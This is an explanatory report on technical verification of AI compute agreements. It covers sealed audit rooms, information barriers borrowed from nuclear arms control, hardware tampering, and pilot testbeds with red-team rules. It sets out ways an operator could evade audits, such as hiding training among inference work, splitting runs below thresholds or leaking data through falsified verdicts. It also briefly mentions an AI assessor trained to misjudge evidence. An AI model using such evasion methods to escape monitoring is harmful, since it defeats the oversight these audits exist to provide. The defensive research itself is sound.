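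*Verification for International AI Governance* calls the conflict between showing compliance and protecting secrets the transparency-security trade-off. The trade-off is worse when the information is more sensitive or when an inspection reveals things unrelated to the rule. It disappears if the other side's spies already know everything the inspection would show. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he was concerned they would expose the security apparatus around his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to look into civilian biotechnology companies and might have learned their trade secrets.

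### What each type of audit could expose

| Type of audit | What it could expose | A way to expose less |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | The size, layout and position of a site | Report only a rough location |
| Checking the company's log | Research priorities, customers' names, the start of a large training run | Let the auditor read entries on site and publish only totals |
| Attestation by the chips | Firmware versions, including any with known flaws | Report only whether each version is on an approved list |
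| Network taps | Messages, weights and code, or only the volume and timing of traffic if the tap sends hashes | Send hashes on a fixed schedule |
| Power sensors | Whether the chips are training or serving customers, and possibly the data they process | Average the readings over time |
| Re-running records | Weights, prompts, training data and code | Work in a sealed room and release only the verdict |
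| Interviews | Anything the employee knows | Agree on the questions beforehand |

Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres much less sensitive than a record of what they computed. A list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Harack and colleagues cite work showing that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from an AI chip even when it uses confidential computing. They think averaged readings cannot do the same. The site-wide meter that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated works with averaged readings, so an operator could accept it with little risk.

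Re-running records exposes the most, and most of the proposed protections are for that step.

### A building that both sides inspect

Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis in a small "trusted cluster". The auditor supplies, secures and runs the machines, so it can rely on the results. The operator controls the space around them to keep its secrets from leaking. Its staff limit what the cluster can send out, block stray radio signals, watch what the screens show, and check that nobody leaves with a storage device. Someone could still bribe a guard, but the operator already runs that risk in its own data centres.

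Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center", ideally in a third country. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building, in case someone attacked it. With several such buildings in different countries, no host could extract concessions by threatening to close one.

The best location depends on whose secrets are at greater risk. In a re-run, nearly all the secrets are the operator's, which favours a room at the audited site because the weights and the customers' text never leave the premises. The auditor has less protection there, because the host government could seize the room. That matters more if the auditor brings secrets too, such as an unpublished test of whether a model can help to design a weapon. An operator that obtained the test could train a model to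 pass it. A neutral building is fairer for such tests, but the operator has to send its weights abroad.

Neither kind of building appears to exist yet. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they say the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

### One record from request to verdict

A sealed room needs to receive requests and send out verdicts, so it would have a one-way optical link in each direction. Each link has a laser at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no command or software fault can make it send data back along the fibre.

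Suppose the auditor picks hash number 48,213, which covers a customer's request to summarise a contract and the model's answer. With the protections proposed so far, the audit could go like this:

1. The auditor's office sends the number and the hash through the inward link. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can check that the message contains no other instructions.
2. The operator loads the contract, the answer, the weights and the settings into two sets of machines, one supplied by each side. Both sets check the data against the hash.
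3. Each set re-runs the request and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then writes a message in a fixed format, with the record's number and either "match" or "no match".
4. The auditor's machine signs its message. The signature method must allow only one valid signature per message, because a choice between several could carry hidden information.
5. The operator compares the two verdicts. If they agree, the operator's transmitter sends the signed message through the outward link at a set time, so that the timing carries no information either.
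6. Both sides wipe the machines. Any disk that held the data stays in the room.

The auditor's office now knows that the declared model produced the recorded answer, but not what the contract said. If the operator holds back an unwelcome verdict, the office will notice, because it expects a message at a set time. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to handle a missing verdict or a disagreement between the machines. They might repeat the test on a third machine from a neutral country.

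*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial proposal with a similar order of events. The provider commits to hashes of its work before the client chooses which part to re-run inside protected hardware.

Even one-word verdicts could leak secrets if the auditor's machine gave false ones on purpose. Suppose the auditor re-runs 3,200 records a day, as in the earlier example, and the operator tolerates three unexplained mismatches a day. There are about 5.5 billion ways to choose which three verdicts to falsify, so the choice can convey about 32 bits a day. At that rate, leaking the one-terabyte model would take about 680 million years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take eight days. The operator should therefore keep such keys out of the room.

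If the auditor received only one pass-or-fail verdict for the whole day's sample, at most one bit would leak each day. When a sample failed, the auditor would know that something was wrong but not which record had failed. Baker and colleagues describe intermediate arrangements, in which the auditor also receives a fixed amount of detail about what needs a closer look.

The auditor can also extract secrets through its questions. If it may ask whether the training data contains any passage it names, it could reconstruct part of the dataset by asking often enough. The operator would therefore want to approve each type of test in advance. Extraction is less of a problem with random re-runs, because the auditor always asks the same question and does not choose the record for its contents.

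Some questions, such as whether a research job was really safety work, do not fit a fixed test. Harack and colleagues suggest that a human assessor could study the material inside the building and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag that observers can see from far away. Because the assessor's memory cannot be wiped, they might have to accept a ban on working for any state or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive material such as source code in tightly controlled rooms.

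An AI agent could do the same job, and the two sides could wipe its memory afterwards. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough. Trust is now a bigger obstacle than capability, because each side would need to be sure the other had not trained the agent to misjudge the evidence.

### Information barriers in arms control

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty. They need to know that the warhead is real, because the state could dismantle a dummy and hide the weapon. Radiation measurements can distinguish the two, but they also reveal details of the design. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains that states treat those details as military secrets and that many experts argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing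 them.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) defines an information barrier as an electronic or software layer that hides the secret measurement and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". British and Norwegian researchers built one as part of their joint work on inspections.

The sealed room is an information barrier for AI, and its parts correspond closely to those of a warhead check.

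| | Warhead check | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Secret object | The warhead | Weights, code and customers' data |
| Secret measurement | Radiation readings | The result of the re-run |
| Reference for comparison | A warhead known to be genuine | The answer whose hash the tap recorded |
| What the inspector sees | Pass or fail | Match or no match |

A trustworthy reference is easier to get in an AI audit than in a nuclear inspection. To get one, a nuclear inspector might have to arrive unannounced at a random launch site and choose a warhead from a missile on active duty. In an AI audit, the tap records the hash before the operator knows whether the auditor will pick it.

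*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) judges a warhead check by whether it accepts real warheads, rejects fakes and reveals no secrets. An AI audit could use the same criteria. The paper proposes measuring privacy by how much the inspector learns. According to the paper, concern about leaks had prevented any practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years. A barrier that works in a laboratory may therefore still not persuade a government.

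Some newer methods scramble the measurement itself, so the inspector can safely see the readings. In one, gamma rays pass through the warhead and then hit an "encrypting foil" whose composition only the host state knows. In simplified numbers, a reading of 3 could mean that half the relevant rays got through the warhead and the foil contained 6 units of an isotope, or that a third got through and the foil contained 9. The inspector cannot tell which, but a genuine warhead and a true copy should give the same reading with the same foil. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that a related method with neutrons is feasible.

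In an AI audit, hashes can serve the same purpose as the foil, but only if the re-run reproduces the recorded answer exactly. If the auditor has to allow for rounding differences, the device that compares the answers must have access to the full answers, not just their hashes.

The barrier in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) uses analogue circuits because nobody can currently inspect a modern digital chip completely. In a test, it compared a depleted uranium dummy with a highly enriched uranium object and rejected the dummy with high confidence. An AI audit can use circuits this simple only in its last step, when a device compares two answers and signals the result, because the re-run still needs fast digital chips.

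### Trusting equipment that the other side may have altered

Each side has to guard against the other tampering with the machines in the room. For simple devices, taking random samples apart is a good defence. Suppose the auditor supplies 20 identical comparison devices, and the operator picks one at random to install and takes the other 19 apart. If dismantling a device always exposes an alteration, the operator will catch an auditor who altered two or more. A single altered device has a 1-in-20 chance of being the one installed, and so escaping detection.

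Buying parts at random from ordinary dealers helps for a similar reason. A saboteur who doesn't know which unit will end up in the room has to alter many of them, which makes a buyer more likely to notice. Random buying doesn't protect against a manufacturer that alters every unit it makes.

Advanced chips are much harder to check. A laboratory has to remove the layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. A leading chip has dozens of layers and tens of billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues suggest working on different layers of several copies at once, or scanning only the security circuits. Harack and colleagues point out that no known method can prove two chips identical, so even dozens of clean samples cannot rule out a flaw in the chip in use.

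Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Some alterations change only the silicon's chemical treatment, and software updates cannot repair them after the chip is installed.

Older, simpler chips partly solve this problem. According to Harack and colleagues, laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. Such chips are too slow to run a frontier model, but they can compare two answers or forward a message. The room could therefore use a fast machine that neither side fully trusts and a slow one that both can check. The fast machine would connect only to the slow one, which would hold the recorded answer. Small programs are also easier to check. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, whereas some programs for isolating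 virtual machines have only tens of thousands.

If both sides run the same check on machines from different suppliers, a hidden function in one machine will produce a mismatch. To avoid this, a saboteur would have to alter both machines in the same way. The protection is weaker if the machines share parts, since two servers with Nvidia chips could have the same flaw. Chinese and American machines would be more independent, but they might round numbers differently and so produce mismatches even on genuine records.

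### The risk from the monitoring equipment

Taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose shared open designs, random inspections and, in many cases, keeping the devices off the internet. Keeping them offline makes it harder for a device to send secrets out and for the auditor to send a sabotage command to many devices at once.

Audits also require operators to keep data they might otherwise delete. Under the gateway design, a thief who broke into the operator's traffic archive could read years of customers' messages. Storing the traffic would breach "zero data retention" contracts. Encrypting the archive would reduce the risk from theft, but those contracts would still need an exception for audits.

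Harack and colleagues accept that verification creates new paths for attack, especially because evidence has to flow almost continuously, but argue that the extra scrutiny could make a site safer than before. Experts from rival states could develop the equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, and cash prizes could encourage outsiders to look for flaws. Sensors that detect tampering by the operator would also detect intruders.

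This reply is convincing for cameras, seals and simple taps, but less so for the sealed room, which holds both the weights and complex machines. Harack and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable attackers.

Publishing the designs also lets an operator study them for ways around the audit. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to publish some details and keep others secret. An operator could then examine the equipment on its premises without knowing every test that the auditor would run.

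A sensor at a military site could also reveal its location, because an enemy could compare the exact time it recorded a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse with readings from elsewhere. Harack and colleagues propose keeping the sensor's readings of such events inside the sealed analysis system. They also want research on data centres in shipping containers, which an armed force could move to an undisclosed place while monitoring continued. For other sites, they recommend that governments avoid putting AI data centres next to secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it.

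## Trials of inspection in arms control and in AI

A government will want to see a rival's equipment work before letting it into its data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear tests in the 1980s. They dealt with it by measuring two real explosions together, and the method they tested went into a treaty. Two later arms-control trials, one on a warship and one with a mock warhead, also produced useful results, but no treaty adopted their methods. Trials in AI are at a much earlier stage. By December 2026 nobody had reported an audit of a whole frontier data centre, and the two main pilots each involve no more than about a rack of chips.

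### Two nuclear explosions in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States took 16 years to ratify it, largely because the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how to measure each other's explosions.

Seismometers in other countries can record the shaking from a nuclear test, and seismologists can estimate the test's explosive power, or yield, from the magnitude of the shaking. The estimate depends on the rock, because seismic waves lose less strength under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, than under the American site in Nevada. As a rough guide, a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.75 to the magnitude, and the difference in rock adds about 0.35 at Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test of 100 kilotons could therefore look like a Nevada test of nearly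 300. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the government had not allowed enough for the rock.

The administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that needs access to the test site, while the Soviet government favoured seismic monitoring. In CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into a hole roughly ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. Instruments send electrical pulses down the cable and time the reflections from its far end. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it, so the reflections return sooner. The yield is calculated from the speed at which the cable shortens.

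In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure one of its explosions by the on-site method. Soviet specialists took part in a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American specialists in one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two sides planned yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, close enough to the limit that the accuracy of the methods mattered. They obtained usable on-site measurements of both explosions, which seismic stations also recorded. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström reported in 1989 that seismic estimates for the Soviet explosion agreed well with the on-site readings, so the trial strengthened the case for the Soviet method as well as the American one.

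Negotiators then wrote both methods into a new protocol, which the two presidents signed in June 1990, 21 months after the second explosion. It gave each side the right to measure yields on site for tests planned above 50 kilotons, to send inspectors for tests above 35, and to use seismic stations in the other country. Cables so close to a warhead can pick up electrical signals that reveal something about its design, so the protocol let the host fit devices that blocked those signals.

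The treaty came into force in December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test. The United States carried out its last test in September 1992, so inspectors had little time to use the methods.

The experiment tested how accurately two cooperating sides could measure each other's explosions. Each host announced its explosion, drilled the extra hole and helped the visitors with their equipment. Neither side tried to falsify the measurements, and the experiment did not cover tests at secret sites.

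### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

The Black Sea experiment of July 1989 tested whether inspectors could tell if a cruise missile on a ship carried a nuclear warhead. Cruise missiles at sea complicated the negotiations on strategic weapons, because nuclear and conventional versions can look alike from outside. The US Navy also had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons.

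The American environmental group NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, both non-governmental bodies, organised the trial. They had already worked together on seismic stations near the Soviet test site. The Soviet navy provided the cruiser *Slava*, with one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launch tube.

The American scientists placed a germanium detector, which measures the energies of gamma rays precisely, against the tube. It recorded gamma rays characteristic of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and the team published its measurements in *Science* in 1990. A Soviet team flew a neutron detector past the ship in a helicopter and detected the warhead from tens of metres away.

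Both detectors could find an unshielded warhead when the scientists knew where to look. Shielding can absorb much of the radiation, so the results did not show that inspectors could search a whole fleet.

No treaty adopted the method. When the two countries signed the START treaty in 1991, they covered nuclear cruise missiles at sea in separate political declarations. Each country said it would deploy no more than 880 of the longer-range ones, but the declarations did not provide for inspections. Later that year both presidents announced that they would remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, again without inspections. The scientists had shown that one kind of check was technically possible, but the American government did not want to let inspectors aboard its ships.

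### The British-Norwegian exercises

In 2007, Britain and Norway began to study whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could monitor the dismantling of a warhead without learning how to build one.

In the main exercise, held in Norway in 2009, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear state and British specialists playing the inspectors. A mock weapon containing a radioactive cobalt source stood in for a warhead, so no real secrets were at risk. The inspectors used seals, tags, cameras and radiation measurements to track the object and its parts from one stage to the next. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host can let inspectors into a sensitive site while controlling what they see.

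The exercises suggested that inspectors could track an object through dismantlement under such restrictions. But the inspectors still needed a way to know that the object at the start was a real weapon, and both sides had to trust the information barrier.

The procedures have not been used under a treaty, because no treaty requires inspectors to watch warheads being dismantled. Britain and Norway reported their work to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later held a larger exercise with the United States and Sweden in 2017. The exercises trained people and exposed practical problems.

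The 1988 experiment had an advantage over the other trials because both governments had already signed a treaty with a numerical limit. They disagreed about whether instruments could check compliance with that limit, so good measurements could remove a specific obstacle. No such treaty exists for AI, so engineers have to guess which claims a future agreement would need an audit to check.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

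Plutonium gives off the same characteristic radiation whoever owns it. The arithmetic in a forbidden training run has no comparable signature, because chips do the same kinds of operation for permitted work. The run does draw current, but an operator can change the pattern of power use by changing the software.

Unlike a dismantled warhead, a model that an operator deletes in front of inspectors can survive as a copy on a disk elsewhere. The British-Norwegian method of following an object from room to room therefore suits chips, which nobody can duplicate, but not model weights. Because inspectors could never be sure that they had found every copy, an agreement would have to control what the operator can compute from then on.

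Data-centre inspectors would also work among far more legitimate activity than nuclear inspectors do. Cankaya and colleagues point out that computing power has many more civilian uses than fissile material. Most data passing through a tap at a frontier site would be ordinary business, and a false alarm could interrupt a service with millions of users.

The speed of change in AI hardware is harder to deal with. The physics of a shock wave in rock was the same in 1990 as in 1988, so negotiators could rely on the earlier measurements. An AI trial that starts on H100s uses chips two generations behind Nvidia's latest. If turning the result into an agreement takes 21 months, many of the chips the agreement covers may be untested types. A tap that works on a server with eight chips may be of little use on a rack that connects 72 chips with copper.

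AI trials have the practical advantage of being easier to repeat. The 1988 experiment needed a nuclear explosion for every measurement, and there were only two. On a small test cluster, a red team can stage hundreds of hidden training runs for little more than the cost of electricity and staff. Engineers can change the equipment after each failure and test it again.

### Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200s

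Amodo Design is building a pilot system for re-running recorded work. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the pilot runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s and combines network taps with DiFR, the test that compares recorded answers with a re-run of the declared model. Such a rack usually holds a few dozen chips, less than a thousandth of those at a 100,000-chip site.

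Amodo gives three examples of claims that such systems might check: that a cluster runs only inference, that it runs a particular approved model, and that its training uses agreed code and data. The pilot's equipment is best suited to checking which model a cluster serves. To support a claim of inference only, Amodo would also have to show that the chips had done nothing else. Its separate projects on power analysis and memory wipes could help with that. It also has projects on packet hashing and tap design.

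Amodo Design treats its three examples as provisional and asks companies and governments which claims matter most. Some of the tools can check several rules, but others work for only one, so a wrong guess about which claims matter could waste a good deal of engineering work. The article names no funder for the pilot, and the grant announced for the firm in 2024 was for work on flexHEG devices.

Amodo has reported no results from the pilot so far. It has published tests of one component, the memory wipe, with partly negative results.

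A wipe has the machine calculate many numbers that it then throws away, which makes cheating slow. In the first design samdorey describes, the machine had to calculate about 2,000 numbers for every one it kept, and filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. The engineers then divided the memory into many smaller blocks and filled them in parallel, which brought the estimate for a whole GB200 server tray, excluding its disks, to under an hour.

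The main failure was the slow speed of writing to the disks. The engineers filled a one-terabyte drive that had an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. After about 12 gigabytes, its speed fell to between 70 and 180 megabytes a second, and filling the whole drive took an hour and 35 minutes. Because of this slowdown, Amodo expects a wipe that includes the disks to take a day or more. It next plans to find out whether it can write to all the disks at once, and whether wiping only part of each system at a time would be enough.

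Amodo also had to correct its first published times because the calculation had left out part of the security requirement. Early figures in this field warrant caution, since a wipe can be made to look fast by making it easier to cheat.

Work on turning the method into a usable audit is further behind. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a status report by Amodo, which found good progress on the algorithms but very little on putting them into use. Amodo rated four areas as "not on track": the security of the machines that do the re-runs, the reporting of results, checks on the installation of taps, and physical security and audits. Red-team attempts to defeat re-computation had not started.

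*Fides*, an open-source simulation of a tap for inference-only rules, gives a similar picture. According to the project's description, Amodo's report lists 17 areas of work, of which four were active and nearly all the others had not started or were not on track, though the description's counts for each grade add up to 18. In one of the simulation's own tests, an operator hid a single training step among inference work in each reporting period. The auditor had about a 46% chance of catching it in any one period and a chance of more than 99% over ten. Both detection rates come from invented records of chip activity. *Fides* classes six of the 17 areas as entirely physical, such as splitting the light in a fibre or securing a building, and no simulation can test those.

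### Lucid's site with sixteen H100s

Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops ways to prove where and how chips run, is setting up a test site at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The institute runs clusters for users in its own country and has agreed to run real workloads through the auditing equipment. The first trial uses two servers with eight H100s each.

The trial covers claims about where the computing takes place, how the operator uses it, and which model the servers have loaded. An operator might claim that the cluster did only inference during a reporting period. Lucid Computing plans to check such claims with several sources of evidence.

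1. The operator signs a list of the jobs it intends to run.
2. A small control board starts before the rest of the server. It checks the firmware of the other parts, gives the server a fixed identity and signs readings of its power use.
3. The CPU and the AI chips produce attestation reports on the software and the model.
4. A programmable network card, together with a device that limits traffic, enforces restrictions on where data can go and commits to measurements of the traffic.
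5. Another machine inside the cluster compares all this evidence with the job list and the agreed rules. It then issues a signed receipt that is linked to the previous one, so nobody can quietly remove a receipt from the series.

An auditor still has to confirm the server's physical location, because until then the control board's identity isn't tied to a place.

The system does not copy or keep the full traffic, which protects customers' messages and avoids the huge archive that the gateway design would need. But an auditor who has only measurements of the traffic cannot later pick an answer and ask for it to be re-computed. Lucid therefore plans separate prototypes for re-computation, which red teams would attack in its partners' research clusters.

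The rules for trying to break the system may be the most valuable part of the project. The host institute decides how to attack it, and Lucid does not see the plan beforehand. The attackers will try to replace firmware through a debugging port or a memory chip, forge attestation reports, falsify power readings and send data over hidden network routes. They will also flood the system with traffic, tamper with the hardware and look for signals that leak secrets. Lucid has to repair the serious flaws they find. It set its pass marks in advance, and before testing begins the two sides agree on how to publish the results, including failures.

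These rules make it harder for Lucid to choose easy tests or hide bad results, which matters because the company hopes to sell this kind of evidence. But outsiders cannot yet judge the red team, because Lucid has not named the institute or said who the attackers are. The institute also runs the cluster, so the attackers should have the same inside knowledge and physical access as a dishonest operator, though not necessarily the skills or budget of a state.

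Lucid describes the institute as government-funded but does not otherwise say how the work is financed. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, which has 15 employees, closed a $13 million investment round on 4 November, but does not link the money to the test site.

The project is due to last 18 months and has no published results yet. By the end, Lucid intends to have a working demonstration on the 16 chips, an open design that others can build, reports on the flaws and a record of how the red team worked. It also wants to have tested its method of estimating computation from power use against known H100 workloads.

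Sixteen H100s are 0.016% of a site with 100,000. At the working rate used in earlier examples, they would take about 150 years to complete the training run of the 500-billion-weight model. Lucid Computing says that nobody has solved how to get from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and proving that technicians have installed them correctly. The trial also cannot detect computing on machines without the equipment. Lucid says the result will not be strong enough for a treaty.

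A small trial is better at exposing flaws than at showing that the equipment would work at a large site. If the red team can forge an attestation report on one server, the same trick will probably work on thousands of identical servers. But if the equipment works on two servers, inspectors would still know little about how often it would raise false alarms across a large site, or whether an operator could hide an extra cable among tens of thousands.

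### Proposals for larger trials

The think tank IFP gives the most detailed plan for larger trials in its response to the July statement by AI employees. It estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification for AI, and considers none of the main technologies mature. Without better tools, governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would have to depend on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026) on the forum LessWrong, adds that working tools could later allow those data centres to reopen, though David says he is not an expert.

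IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to lead a consortium with AI companies. The consortium would first set up shared test clusters, because a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Companies would donate much of the equipment.

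The next stage would be a competition in which teams try to cheat and to catch each other cheating. Each team would get a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, which is enough for about 700 H100s, and a budget to develop its own auditing equipment. Judges would look for weaknesses in the designs before anyone built them. The teams would make mock agreements with one another, based on rules that companies and governments say they might want. If an agreement allowed only inference, for example, a team could win a prize by training a model without being caught, or by proving that another team had done so.

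A competition of this kind would include an opponent with a reason to deceive the instruments, which the 1988 experiment lacked. The prize would still be a poor substitute for what a state might gain by breaking a real treaty, and a team might keep its best trick secret for later use. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which proposes a version of the tap-and-re-run design, recommends an inexpensive first step in which critics attack the design on paper before engineers take it into a laboratory.

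IFP proposes that the consortium then build a pilot data centre in which auditors could verify all the work. The pilot would test whether the separate parts function together at a reasonable cost while the site runs realistic frontier workloads. IFP expects this to take several attempts, and wants intelligence agencies among the attackers. It also recommends a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests.

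IFP's recommendation for work with China is more modest. It suggests that the two governments use their new dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would use and in what circumstances, such as audits of each other or by a third party. These talks could guide research in each country, but they would not be a joint trial like the one in 1988. IFP also recommends that countries with national AI institutes, including China, work towards common verification techniques.

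Companies have so far taken part in narrower exercises. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a protected computing area. The model's owner and the evaluator each had code they wanted to hide from the other. In the pilot's design, software breaks the code into small standard pieces, the hidden parts can use only approved functions that cannot reach the network, and both sides must approve the job before it runs. The pilot did not fully achieve this design. It also covered only one evaluation of one model, so it offers no evidence about what else the owner's chips were doing.

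Nvidia's location checks cover many more chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that the company will send inspectors to customers' sites and require foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. The visits are meant to catch smuggling, but they could also provide practical experience of counting chips in working data centres.

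## What a trial audit must show before it is relied on

Someone has to decide which results from the pilots now under way would justify relying on an audit. The parties should agree on these pass marks before a trial starts, because a team that has worked on its equipment for two years will be tempted to call almost any result a success. The pass marks also depend on the rule being checked, since equipment that reliably identifies the model a cluster serves may not help verify a cap on training.

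### Eight tests and their sources

Baker and colleagues judged each verification method by its effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of setup and cost. Their list covers most of what a trial has to measure. The IAEA, which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, also asks how much material could go missing unnoticed, and for how long. The table applies these ideas to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and an operator with the equivalent of a million H100s.

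| Test | Illustrative pass mark | Source of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest violation detected | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the cap | IAEA |
| Detection probability | 90% for a violation of that size | Baker and colleagues |
| Time to detection | Before the hidden run is half finished | IAEA |
| False alarms | 1 in 10,000 daily checks of a site | Baker and colleagues |
| Secrets leaked | Nothing beyond the agreed verdicts | Baker and colleagues |
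| Slowdown and cost | 1% less work from the chips, 1–2% on the cost of the site | Baker and colleagues |
| Red team | No misses in 60 attempts with each main method | Baker and colleagues, IFP |
| Repeatability | A second team reaches the same verdicts | Ordinary scientific practice |

Only three of the pass marks have a published basis. Baker and colleagues proposed halving the threshold, Shavit used a 90% detection probability, and Petrie and Aarne suggested the cost range. The others follow from the arithmetic in the rest of this section, and negotiators could reasonably choose different ones.

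### A significant quantity of computing

Nuclear inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At a given plant, inspectors must check enough to conclude that no such amount has gone missing.

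Under a cap on training, the equivalent would be the computing needed to train one forbidden model. It has to be an amount of FLOP, because a percentage means different things at different sites. For an operator with a million H100s, the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve is 60,000 chips. At 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, they could do

60,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

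For an operator with 100,000 H100s, the same 6% would be only 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The hidden 6%, or 60,000 chips, could therefore train almost two models of that size in 90 days. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the FLOP figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, and calls the statement "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

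Given that statement, a 6% error is hard to accept. If undetected work has to stay below half the cap, the lowest cap that an audit with that error could support for this operator is nearly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the year's Claude models would have fallen well below it. A cap of 10²⁶ would require an error of no more than 1.6%, and a cap of 10²⁵ no more than 0.16%. The 10²⁵ figure matters because Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start there, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. An auditor would need to detect runs of that size to know whether a developer had declared them all, even though a threshold for regulation is not a cap.

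The computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by IT之家, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for more. Each time the computing needed for a given model halves, an audit must be twice as precise to give the same assurance. A trial should therefore report the smallest violation its equipment can detect, so governments can tell when the equipment is no longer good enough.

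The amount also depends on what the operator starts with. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the IAEA's significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, three times the figure for highly enriched uranium, because a state would still have to enrich it further. An operator with a permitted frontier model is closer to a state that already has highly enriched uranium. Turning that model into a forbidden one may take much less computing than training a forbidden model from scratch, so the rule may need a lower threshold for further training.

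Limits could also be set on something other than FLOP. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. An auditor could measure a declared model's loss by running it on sample text, but could not test a hidden model this way and would still have to look for unexplained computing.

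### How quickly the audit has to notice

The IAEA also estimates that a state would need 7–10 days to turn stolen plutonium metal into the metal parts of a bomb, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to check the material more often when this time is short.

For a hidden training run, the equivalent is the time from the first diverted chip to the finished model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 48 days on 60,000 H100s but less than three days on a million. The IAEA distinguishes between abrupt diversion, where a state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, where it takes small amounts over time. An operator that used all of its million chips for three days would have to stop serving customers, who would notice without an auditor's help. Diverting 2% of those chips for five months would produce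 the same model with much less disruption. A trial should include both kinds of diversion, because an instrument that detects sudden changes may miss gradual ones.

An operator can also split a forbidden run into jobs that each fall below the threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud providers to detect this. The red team should try splitting a run too, preferably across several accounts and sites.

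Anyone can copy a model once its training is finished, so an audit that finds the run afterwards can support a penalty but cannot prevent the model from being built. Shavit's inspection schedule aimed to catch a run within 30 days of its end. A rule meant to prevent dangerous models needs a stricter pass mark, such as detecting the run before it is half finished. With 60,000 chips, that deadline would fall 24 days into the run.

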